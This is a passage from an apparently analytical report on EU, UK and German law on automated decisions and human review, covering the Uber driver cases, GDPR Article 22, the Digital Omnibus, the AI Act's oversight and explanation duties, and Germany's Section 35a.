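Respondents also raised the problem that mistakes often result from choices made higher up, such as which data to use or how many flags to accept. Better reviewers would not solve this, and an organisation may blame the reviewer for the mistakes. The reviewer's presence can make the system look legitimate while it becomes harder to hold anyone to account. One respondent wanted large organisations to name a senior person responsible for the whole process, and wanted managers to be trained too.

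### Three hundred accounts a day

Suppose a ride-hailing company employs a reviewer who handles 300 flagged accounts in an eight-hour day. Without breaks, the reviewer has 96 seconds for each account. That is enough time to read the software's reason for the flag and glance at a few trips, but not to call the driver, wait for an answer and compare it with the record.

If a careful review takes 15 minutes, one person can complete 32 a day. The company would then need between nine and ten reviewers for its 300 accounts. A strict version of Uber's rule would require two people to review each case separately and agree, which would raise the number to about 19.

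But an average can hide a sensible division of labour. Perhaps 200 of the flags are obvious false alarms that take 30 seconds each to dismiss. That leaves 380 minutes for the other 100 accounts, or just under four minutes each. The quick decisions do no harm here because they all favour the driver. Article 22 covers decisions that seriously affect someone, so the relevant measure is how long the reviewer spends on the accounts they close. Four minutes is still very little time for a decision to end someone's work on the platform.

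The other parts of the test might count for or against this reviewer. A former driver who has full access to the trip records and reinstates 40 accounts a day without asking anyone's permission is clearly doing more than confirming the software's choice. But a reviewer who sees only a risk score and has never reinstated anybody would fail the test even with an hour for each case. If no driver has had a chance to respond, the company will also find it hard to distinguish its practice from the one the Amsterdam court called symbolic.

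No authority has set a minimum review time, and a company could easily get around one by making its staff wait before they click. But a company that knows its reviewers have 96 seconds per case should expect a court to ask what they can find out in that time.

### From complaint to fine

The fine came about six years after the French drivers complained in 2020, and four years after the conduct it punishes ended. The appeal could take several more years. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in 2024, for transferring their data to the United States. Uber is contesting both.

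Large fines often end up in court. An analysis from May 2026, cited by PPC Land, found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far. Fines of any size are also very rare in the Netherlands, where 0.03% of the AP's cases between 2018 and 2023 led to one. This figure covers the whole GDPR, not just Article 22.

A rare fine can deter if it is big enough, and a company with a turnover like Uber's now has a reason to hire reviewers. The threat is weaker for a small firm that no regulator has ever contacted. A fine also doesn't repay the people who lost income. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

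The drivers in both disputes depended on organisations of this kind. Worker Info Exchange and a union supported the cases in Amsterdam, and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme gathered the French complaints. Few people could run such a case alone, and many would not know they had a case. In a survey the AP published in April 2026, almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could ask for a person to step in when software makes a decision about them.

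Drivers notice when their account stops working, but a rejected job applicant usually can't tell whether a person or a program read the application. Complaints are therefore a poor way to find violations in recruitment, and regulators will have to look for them. On 11 November 2026, Europe's data protection authorities chose automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of their joint enforcement action for 2027, according to the European Data Protection Board's *EDPB adopts statement on review of the Republic of Korea adequacy*. They will examine tools that screen candidates, including those that use AI, and check whether employers respect Article 22 and applicants' right of access to information about such decisions. Each national authority can choose whether to take part.

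### A human decision for platform workers

EU lawmakers have since passed a stricter rule for drivers, couriers and others who work through apps. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and any other decision that does equivalent harm. It covers self-employed people as well as employees. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

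This rule omits the word "solely", which in the GDPR gave Uber room to argue about how much its staff had contributed. It also has no exception for decisions necessary for a contract. A platform that automatically suspends a driver therefore cannot defend itself by offering a review afterwards. The directive requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them. It also protects these people from dismissal for doing that job. That protection addresses a weakness in the GDPR, under which a reviewer may have the formal power to disagree with the software but good reason to fear using it.

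James Farrar, the general secretary of the drivers' union, warned in 2023 that the directive, then a proposal, would be a "pointless paper tiger" unless governments enforced it. The directive's requirement of a human decision can be evaded in the same way as Article 22. A platform could have an employee confirm 300 suspensions a day and record each as a human decision. National courts would then face the same question as the Amsterdam judges did in 2023, and they would need similar evidence to answer it.

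The directive's requirement of a human decision also leaves out much of what determines a driver's income. In 2023 the appeal court treated Uber's automated pricing and allocation of rides as decisions covered by Article 22, reasoning that they recur with every passenger and together considerably affect what drivers earn. A single fare is unlikely to do as much harm as losing an account, so the directive probably does not require a person to set it. Nobody could review every fare, because the app has to offer the ride within moments.

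Drivers are now testing whether Article 22 covers these decisions. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons in a Dutch collective action, accuses Uber of unlawfully automating both pay and the allocation of rides. A preliminary estimate the foundation commissioned from the consultancy Oxera found that 48% of the drivers in its Dutch data earned less per hour as a result, losing an average of €7,508 a year. These are the claimant's figures, and Uber will have the chance to dispute them. If the court agrees that Article 22 applies, Uber will have to show that an exception applies or change the system, since it could not realistically have a person review every ride.

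## Two attempts to loosen the rule, in Britain and in the EU

Uber needs an exception only because Article 22 generally bans significant decisions made by software alone. Britain dropped that general ban on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in the UK GDPR, the version of the regulation that Britain kept after leaving the EU. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a narrower change that would keep a list of permitted cases but make the exception for contracts much easier to use.

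### Britain's four articles

The British Parliament passed the new articles as part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and uses the same test as the EU for whether a decision is significant. The British text is clearer about human involvement, because the EU has that test only in regulators' guidance and court rulings. Anyone who applies the British test must also consider how far profiling produced the decision, so a company will find it harder to rely on an employee who added nothing to a score.

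Article 22B contains what remains of the ban. If a significant decision uses sensitive data, software may not make it alone unless one of two conditions is met. The first is that the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data behind the decision. The second is that the decision is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and there is a substantial public interest in using the sensitive data. The article also bars solely automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground that lets organisations use data for listed purposes, such as preventing crime, without weighing those purposes against the person's interests.

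Outside those two situations, lenders, landlords and employers may now let software turn people down without needing consent, a contract or an authorising law. They still need one of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, and discrimination law still applies.

In return, Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant decision that software makes alone. The organisation must give people information about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The third paragraph of the EU's Article 22 contains a similar list, but EU law puts the duty to inform in a separate part. The duty in Article 22C concerns decisions taken about the particular person, which suggests that a general sentence in a privacy policy will not be enough.

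Article 22D lets a government minister decide which kinds of involvement count as meaningful, through regulations that both Houses of Parliament must approve. The minister can also specify which decisions are significant and add to the safeguards. The first power could be used to protect people, for example by excluding review by someone who cannot change the outcome, but it could also be used to count a quick check of a batch of cases as meaningful. Decisions checked that way would no longer be solely automated, so the people affected would lose both the safeguards in Article 22C and the restriction in Article 22B. Much of the protection therefore depends on a definition that a government can change without a new Act. Where no such regulations apply, companies have to rely on how the data protection regulator, and ultimately the courts, interpret "meaningful involvement".

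### When a signature is not enough

British public law separately requires ministers, councils and other public bodies to make reasonable inquiries before a decision, even when a person makes it. The leading case is *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council*, reported in 1977. A newly elected council had halted its predecessor's plan to abolish grammar schools, which select pupils by ability. The education secretary ordered it to go ahead with the plan, partly because he thought too little time remained to select pupils properly. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against him. Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must ask the right question and "take reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information".

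Suppose an AI system summarises a homeless applicant's file for a council officer and recommends refusing emergency housing because the applicant can stay with a brother. A letter further down the file shows that the brother has since moved abroad, but the officer reads only the summary and signs. The officer had full authority to decide, but a court could still find the refusal unlawful because the officer did not take reasonable steps to learn the facts. Regulations under Article 22D would not prevent that finding, since they define meaningful involvement only for the purposes of data protection law.

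The duty has limits. In *R (Plantagenet Alliance) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2014), a dispute about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that public bodies generally decide for themselves how much to investigate, and that a court should intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. Officials have long relied on summaries by colleagues, so relying on one written by software is unlikely to be a breach by itself. The applicant's case would be stronger if the council knew that its system tended to miss recent letters. Even if the applicant won, the court would normally send the case back, and the officer could read the letter and refuse again for another reason. A customer refused by a bank cannot use the duty.

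### The Commission's wording

The Commission's change to Article 22 is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the package's promised savings at €5 billion by 2029. That figure covers the whole package, including cookie banners and security incident reporting, so it does not show what companies would save on automated decisions.

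The proposal would rewrite the first two paragraphs of Article 22 as follows.

| | GDPR today | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | People have "the right not to be subject to" a significant decision based solely on automated processing | Such a decision "may be based solely on automated processing", but "only where" an exception applies |
| Contract exception | The decision "is necessary for entering into, or performance of, a contract" | The same test, "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means" |

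The European network of digital rights groups EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The first row of the table only partly supports this. A rule that allows something "only where" certain conditions are met still forbids it everywhere else, and the proposal adds no new exception. The new wording could still matter in court, because judges usually interpret exceptions to a right narrowly and might read a list of permitted cases more generously. The CJEU also derived its "prohibition in principle" from the present text, so companies would have a reason to reopen the question of whether Article 22 is a prohibition.

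The change in the second row makes the bigger difference. At present, a company that relies on the contract exception must explain why a less intrusive method would not work, and the obvious alternative is to have an employee look at the refusals. The Commission's text would make that alternative irrelevant. Recital 38 of the proposal, which explains the change, would still require a company to choose the less intrusive of several equally effective *automated* methods, but the company would not have to compare any of them with a human.

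This would make it irrelevant whether the supplier could afford manual checks, the question that decided the Austrian energy case. Under the Commission's text, a supplier with ten applicants a month could rely on the exception as easily as one with 10,000. The decision itself would still have to be necessary for the contract. Lenders would nearly always pass that test, because a lender has to decide whether to lend before it signs a loan agreement. Uber would find it harder to show that it had to close an account because of low ratings.

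The package would also affect how people find out about automated decisions. Under the Commission's text, a company could refuse a request for access to personal data if the person was abusing the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, criticised both this restriction and the looser rules on automated decisions. People who suspect that software dismissed them may ask for their data because they are considering a lawsuit, and an employer could call that an abuse.

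### Deleted in February, back in April

National governments negotiate such proposals in the Council of the EU, whose presidency drafts compromise texts. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor adopted a joint opinion on the package in February 2026. Later that month the presidency circulated its first draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), which dropped the change to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the deletion.

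The change returned two months later in a weaker form. *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from the Council of the EU, describes a compromise that several governments had requested. The compromise kept the right "not to be subject to" an automated decision and left the GDPR's three exceptions unchanged. The presidency moved the clarification about contracts to recital 38, under which a company does not have to show that only software could have made the decision.

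Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals cannot override its articles. A court could therefore give the clarification less weight than if it stood in Article 22. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains more broadly that the Council "trims the statute, fattens the recitals" and leaves more to the regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary. This is a reasonable description of the change to Article 22, since authorities would have to decide how far the recital softens the word "necessary".

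By June the presidency had produced five compromise texts. The draft negotiating mandate, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026), kept both the right and recital 38. The current exception applies if the *decision* is necessary for a contract, but under the draft "such processing", meaning the automated processing, must be necessary. Read by itself, this wording sets a harder test for companies, although the recital is meant to make things easier for them.

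The draft also softened the change to access requests. A company could refuse a request as abusive only if it demonstrated "an abusive intention". However, the recitals to an earlier version, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, gave the example of a request made to "adversely affect a judicial procedure". An employer facing a claim from a dismissed worker could try to use that wording too.

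The governments agreed on their position, document ST 14756/26, on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The German objections it describes concerned cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, not automated decisions.

The European Parliament has yet to settle its position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that it largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft. Members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the package, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Rudl expects Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027, after which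 it will negotiate with the Council. National leaders had wanted the package agreed by the end of 2026, as happened with the separate law that delayed parts of the AI Act. The present Article 22 applies until the two institutions agree on a replacement.

### Certainty against a default

The first argument for loosening the rule is that companies have to decide how to process applications before they know whether an authority will consider their automation "necessary". The Working Party's guidance suggests a strict test, but the Austrian authority accepted a calculation that almost any large company could pass. Two lenders with identical systems could therefore receive different answers in different countries. A firm can avoid the risk by involving a person in every case, but that costs money and delays the many applicants whom the software would have approved at once.

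Loosening the ban could also help applicants. A ban encourages companies to add a reviewer and then declare that the decision is no longer automated. The fourth Uber driver lost the special right to an explanation because Uber had interviewed him. If a company may automate openly, provided that it explains and reviews its decisions on request, it has less reason to pay someone to approve them without real scrutiny. The British rule keeps some of this incentive, because a company can still escape the safeguards by showing meaningful involvement, but companies no longer need a reviewer to avoid a ban.

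Opponents object that mistakes go uncorrected when nobody complains. Suppose a lender's software wrongly refuses 500 people in a year, and one in five asks for a review. The other 400 never get one. A rule that requires a person to examine refusals beforehand covers all 500, although it is uncertain how many of the mistakes that person would catch.

The default also matters to regulators. Under the British rule, the Dutch authority's finding that no human had intervened at Uber would not by itself establish a breach. The regulator would have to show that Uber had failed to inform drivers or to give them a proper review when they asked, so it would have to investigate how Uber handled complaints as well as how its software worked. Both are possible, but investigating the software is simpler and does not depend on drivers having complained.

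The objection is weaker where companies already qualify for an exception. The present GDPR gives their applicants only a right of review, so neither reform takes a prior human decision away from them. The loss falls on people dealing with organisations that could afford to have someone check refusals but would no longer have to.

### One loan refusal under three rules

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies online for a loan of 6,000 in the local currency. The lender's software checks her income, bank transactions and credit score, and refuses her within a minute. No employee sees the application. The lender refuses 200 people a week. At 15 minutes each, checking these refusals would take 50 hours a week.

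Under the present EU rule, the refusal is unlawful unless an exception applies. She has not given explicit consent and no law authorises the decision, so the lender relies on the contract exception. Checking its refusals would take staff fifty hours a week, which is less than two full-time posts, and an authority could reasonably conclude that the lender should have had them checked. The authority could then order the lender to change its process even if she had never objected. A lender with 20,000 refusals a week would need 125 people working 40 hours each to check them, so it would have a much better chance of keeping its system, and its customers would have to ask for a review.

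In Britain, both lenders may refuse her automatically. They must tell her about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. If the software mistook a one-off hospital bill for a gambling debt, she can send the receipt to someone at the lender, but she has to start the process herself.

The Commission's text would lead to nearly the same result as the British rule. The lender has to make some decision before it can offer her a contract, and it would no longer matter that an employee could have made it. Article 22(3) would still entitle her to a review afterwards. Under the Council's June draft, the smaller lender would probably win too, but she could argue that the article still requires the automated processing to be necessary and that a recital cannot change this.

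The answer may change if the software used the hospital bill as information about her health. The stricter conditions for sensitive data would then apply under all three rules, and an ordinary consumer loan is unlikely to meet them without her explicit consent.

The British rule and the Commission's text differ more in how they treat the agency that supplied her credit score. Under the Schufa ruling, the agency has made an automated decision of its own if the lender draws strongly on that score. The Commission's wider exception would help the agency little because it has no contract with her, so it would still need an authorising law or her consent. British courts may consider the Schufa ruling but do not have to follow it. Even if they followed it, the agency could calculate the score without needing an exception, as long as it used no sensitive data, did not rely on a recognised legitimate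 interest and offered her the safeguards in Article 22C.

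## The EU AI Act and its duty to make systems overseeable

A lender can take a decision out of Article 22 by having an employee really weigh the application, and Britain's replacement for it works much the same way. The EU AI Act's main duties, however, apply to high-risk systems whether or not a person also weighs the decision. A system is high-risk because of the purpose its provider built it for. Adding a person does not change that purpose, so it "has no effect on the classification", according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

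The Act instead requires human oversight of every high-risk system. Under Article 14, people must be *able* to oversee the system, but nobody has to make or even look at each decision. Only two rules on biometric identification and a recital about judges come closer to requiring a human decision.

The GDPR continues to apply alongside the Act. The same software may therefore satisfy Article 14 and still break Article 22.

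### What an overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The provider must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use.

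Article 14 allows two types of oversight measure. The provider builds some into the system before selling it, where technically feasible. For example, a screen might show which facts led to a recommendation. The provider identifies others for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second employee check large repayment demands. Either type can be enough alone if it suits the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. A provider can therefore leave much of the oversight to deployers, as long as it works out beforehand what they should do.

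The measures must give overseers five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, well enough to notice when something goes wrong, and to interpret its output. If a benefits system displays 70, an official needs to know whether that means the applicant has a 70% probability of being eligible or ranks above 70% of other applicants.

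Overseers must be free to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it, with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For software that pays benefits, a safe state should presumably mean that people still receive their money.

The fifth ability concerns automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. The Act requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of this possible tendency, and someone who is aware of it can still approve every output.

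Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, explains these duties in its non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025). The guideline distinguishes between taking part in every decision cycle, monitoring the system as it runs, and deciding when and how to use it. The agency considers the first impossible or undesirable in many cases. This fits Article 14, which allows all three.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing data such as their faces with a database. If a camera in a railway station matches a passer-by to a watch list, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not cover an airport gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo, because the gate only verifies a claimed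 identity.

EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. A false match in these areas may lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exceptions could remove the safeguard where people need it most. When the police use facial recognition on recorded footage, Article 26 still forbids them to take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the result. "Solely" is likely to cause the same disputes here as it has in Article 22 of the GDPR.

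### A benefits office and its supplier

A regional office that pays housing support might buy an AI system to assess who is eligible. Annex III of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists high-risk uses. They include systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The office's system is therefore high-risk unless an exemption applies.

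The Act calls the supplier of a system its "provider". Before the sale, the provider must build in the means of oversight, write instructions for using the system and register it in an EU database. It also checks its own compliance. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometrics currently involves outside assessors, according to the preamble of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026.

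AESIA uses a similar system as one of its worked examples. It recommends telling the people who grant aid, in ordinary language, how accurate the system's predictions have been and whether it treats similar families alike. Technicians should get the same information in technical form. The system should also explain to families why they received a certain amount or nothing, and what would have had to be different for them to succeed. The explanation of what would have had to be different resembles one that the EU's Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

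The office is the deployer, so the European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires it to follow the supplier's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the office controls the input data, it must make sure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative. As a public authority, the office may not use the system if it finds that the supplier has not registered it.

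The office must also monitor the system while it runs. If the office has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the supplier and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI systems. The Act otherwise leaves the office free to organise its own staff and resources, including how many overseers it employs and how many applications they open.

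Article 26 sets a minimum of six months for keeping the system's automatic logs, much shorter than the seven years of OQ's dispute over her Schufa score. But the period must also suit the system's purpose, which is a good argument for keeping logs of benefit decisions at least until the deadline for appeals has passed.

### What a refused applicant can demand

Suppose the office turns down a single mother. It must tell her, without being asked, that it used a high-risk system in her case, even if the software only assisted the official who made the decision.

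She can then request an explanation. *Article 86* gives this right to people affected by a decision that a deployer based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The office must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers every area in Annex III except critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water or electricity.

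Article 86 does not contain the word "solely", so the mother has the right to an explanation even if an official spent an hour on her file, provided the decision was based on the system's output. Article 86 would probably also have helped the Uber driver whose interview with the company ruled out an explanation under the GDPR, if Uber's rule-based software counted as AI.

According to a commentary from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, the new right is likely to have limited practical effect because it is secondary to the GDPR's right and covers only high-risk systems. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so it adds little for someone refused by software alone. It matters more for the many decisions that a person formally makes with the help of a score.

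The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The Act itself gives the mother no right to have a person reconsider her case. If the explanation shows that the software overlooked one of her children, she has to use the GDPR or an ordinary appeal to get the refusal changed.

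She can also complain to the market surveillance authority, as can anyone with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*. But the authority supervises AI systems and does not award benefits, so it might make the supplier correct the software while she still goes without the housing support.

The Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, are for practices it bans, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. A supplier or deployer that breaches its duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures. Each member state decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies, so a public office might face no fine for appointing an untrained overseer, even if its supplier could be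 fined for a missing override function.

### Systems that only prepare a decision

A provider can exempt a system in Annex III from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. The European Commission's text of *Article 6* lists four kinds of system that qualify: those that perform a narrow procedural task, those that improve the result of work a person has already completed, those that detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions but do not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review, and those that do preparatory work for an assessment. The provider decides whether its system fits. If it does, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies, and people who are refused something with the system's help have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

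The benefits office could use exempt software for several jobs. The Commission's draft guidelines give the example of a tool that shows an official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines without analysing the case. Software that returns incomplete forms to applicants could also be exempt. A system that recommends whether to grant the benefit could not be exempt, because it plays a decisive part in the assessment. A system that scores an applicant's documents or labels them "useful" or "less useful" for the official could not be exempt either.

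The draft also tries to stop providers from avoiding the rules by splitting up a system. If several modules together materially influence a decision, they count as one high-risk system even if some of them would be exempt on their own. The same reasoning applies to AI agents that act together.

A system that profiles people can never be exempt, so the exemption should be unavailable for almost any software that assesses individual benefit claims.

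A tool that only summarises applications, like the one that misled the council officer about the homeless applicant's brother, is harder to classify. Its provider could call the summary preparatory. The Commission's draft guidelines suggest otherwise, since they would exempt a tool for visa files only if it does not "filter out or hide documents", and any summary leaves things out. But the provider is the first to decide how to classify the tool, and the guidelines are neither final nor binding on the courts.

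These judgements are subject to some checks. The provider must document its assessment and register the exempt system in the EU database, a requirement that the amending law simplified but did not abolish. A market surveillance authority can ask for the assessment and penalise a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. But the authority must first suspect a problem, and applicants cannot alert it if nobody tells them that the tool exists.

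### How good oversight has to be

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them "effectively", without setting a standard for how well those people must perform. The Act requires providers to declare how accurate a system is, but not how many of its mistakes the overseers catch.

Such a figure would not be hard to obtain. AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system produces wrong results to test whether its users rely on it too much. If the benefits office put 20 wrong recommendations into a month's work and its overseers corrected only five, it would learn that they miss three errors in four, at least of that kind. But Article 14 does not settle whether this is a breach.

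A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, objects that the Act relies on oversight although "there is no evidence that it actually works". Experiments with human reviewers can partly settle whether that is right. The lack of a measure of how well oversight works is a problem even if many overseers do well, because a regulator needs a way to identify those who do not.

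The amending law also weakened a related duty on training. Organisations that provide or use AI previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. They now have to support the development of such literacy but need not guarantee any particular level for anyone. The change matters less for overseers of high-risk systems than for other employees, because Article 26 still requires overseers to have competence and training. But the Act does not specify how a regulator should test their competence either.

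Technical standards could answer some of these questions. European standards bodies are preparing one on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, which was still in development when AESIA revised its guide in December 2025. Once the EU has published a harmonised standard's reference in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. For many providers the standard will therefore probably matter more than the wording of Article 14. They will have good reason to run a forced-error test if the standard calls for one, but most are unlikely to go beyond an override button and a training manual if that is all it requires.

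The Commission must also publish guidelines on the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26. Its draft of 19 May 2026 covers only classification. Consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The Future of Privacy Forum's overview also lists guidance on banned practices, the definition of AI, general-purpose models and AI-generated content, but none on oversight. Until the Commission publishes some, suppliers have to rely on national guides like the Spanish one.

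### Failures that individual rights miss

Despite these weaknesses, design duties can address failures that the individual right in Article 22 hardly touches. The amending law's preamble mentions bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and vulnerability to attack among the risks that the Act's requirements address. The single mother cannot tell from her refusal letter whether the software turns down single parents more often than couples with the same income, but an overseer who can compare hundreds of cases may notice.

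Suppose the benefits office receives 2,000 applications a week and employs two overseers, who together work 75 hours a week. If they reviewed every application, they would have two and a quarter minutes for each. They could instead take a random sample of 100 and spend 45 minutes on each. If the software wrongly refuses 40 people a week, the sample will include two of them on average.

This looks much worse for the other 38 than a rule that requires someone to examine every refusal. But both mistakes in the sample may have the same cause, for example because the software counts a disability payment as income. If so, the overseers can stop the system and have the supplier correct it for future applicants. Under a right of review on request, if one in five of the 40 complained, eight different officials would each review one case, and they might all miss the pattern.

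Article 26 requires the office to suspend a risky system and report it, but not to reopen the refusals it has already sent. The people harmed by the mistake may never hear of it unless the office decides to go back through its files or they exercise rights of their own. The overseers also have to find the mistake first, and nobody is required to measure how well they do so.

### The delay and the systems that came first

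The oversight duties were to apply to the stand-alone uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and Parliament and the governments agreed on it in May 2026. The amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. It postponed the high-risk rules for those uses by 16 months and the rules for AI in regulated products by a year.

| Date | What applies |
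|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The right to an explanation in Article 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26, for uses in Annex III such as credit, hiring and benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Lawmakers justified the delay on the grounds that standards and national regulators were late. Member states should have designated their market surveillance authorities by August 2025. A year later, only a limited number, including Ireland, Italy and Latvia, had notified the Commission of a contact point, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The duty would have been difficult to enforce without standards or regulators. But the delay means that suppliers do not have to give anyone a way to stop or override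 a benefits system until more than three years after the Act became law.

The new dates also make it unclear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 takes effect. The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and lawmakers did not postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A deployer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists, and that lawmakers would have postponed the right if they had wanted to. Even if the applicant is right, the office's duty to inform her about the system starts only in December 2027, so before then she may not know there is a system to ask about.

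Annex III systems on sale before 2 December 2027 will be exempt from the high-risk rules unless someone substantially modifies them after that date, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Under the amending law's preamble, a supplier that has lawfully sold a single unit can keep selling others of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same.

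If a supplier sold the first copy of a credit-scoring system in November 2027, a bank could therefore buy that system in 2032 without the controls that Article 14 requires. Few suppliers are likely to leave their software unchanged for that long, since competitors will improve theirs. But the rule gives suppliers a reason to rush products to market before the deadline and to avoid large changes afterwards, including changes that would help people oversee the system.

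Public authorities that use old systems, and their suppliers, must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. If the housing-support system goes on sale before December 2027 and stays as it is, an applicant rejected in 2029 may still be dealing with an office that the Act does not require to assign anyone to oversee the system.

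## Government offices and which decisions an official must take

The AI Act's oversight duties do not yet apply, but national law already limits which decisions an authority's software can make alone. Article 22 of the GDPR allows for such laws by making an exception for decisions that a law authorises. In Germany, whether software can decide alone depends on how much choice the law leaves to the official. France allows more automation but requires a person to handle appeals.

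### Rules and discretion in Germany

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority issue an administrative act (a binding ruling in an individual case) entirely by machine if another legal provision permits this and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement (lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). The section dates from 1 January 2017 and was introduced by a law to modernise tax procedure, as Ludwigs and Velling explain.

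An official has discretion if the law leaves open what to do once the facts are clear. Statutes usually express this with "may". A margin of judgement applies at an earlier step, where the authority has the final say on whether a case meets a legal condition that calls for evaluation. Marking an exam is the classic example, since a court will not normally re-mark the paper.

In a simplified example, a town charges €30 for parking for more than two hours, and a camera records a car that stayed for two hours and forty minutes. An official would have nothing to weigh, so software can issue the charge if a law permits it. But the town may waive a charge that would cause undue hardship. The driver writes that she lives on benefits and overstayed because her father had collapsed in a shop. Someone now has to judge whether this is undue hardship, and then choose whether to waive all of the charge,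 part of it or nothing. Two conscientious officials could lawfully give different answers. Section 35a does not let software make this decision alone, even if a program could predict what officials usually do.

The distinction between fixed rules and discretion is sensible. A fixed rule allows only one correct result for a given set of facts, so the authority can test beforehand whether its program applies the rule correctly. Legislatures grant discretion because they cannot foresee every situation, and neither can the people who design a program.

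But a correctly applied rule still produces the wrong result if the facts are wrong. Tarkowski's *Poland* describes a network of speed cameras that fined drivers automatically but failed to fine those driving electric cars. The national vehicle register had incomplete data on these cars, so the software mistook them for exempt vehicles.

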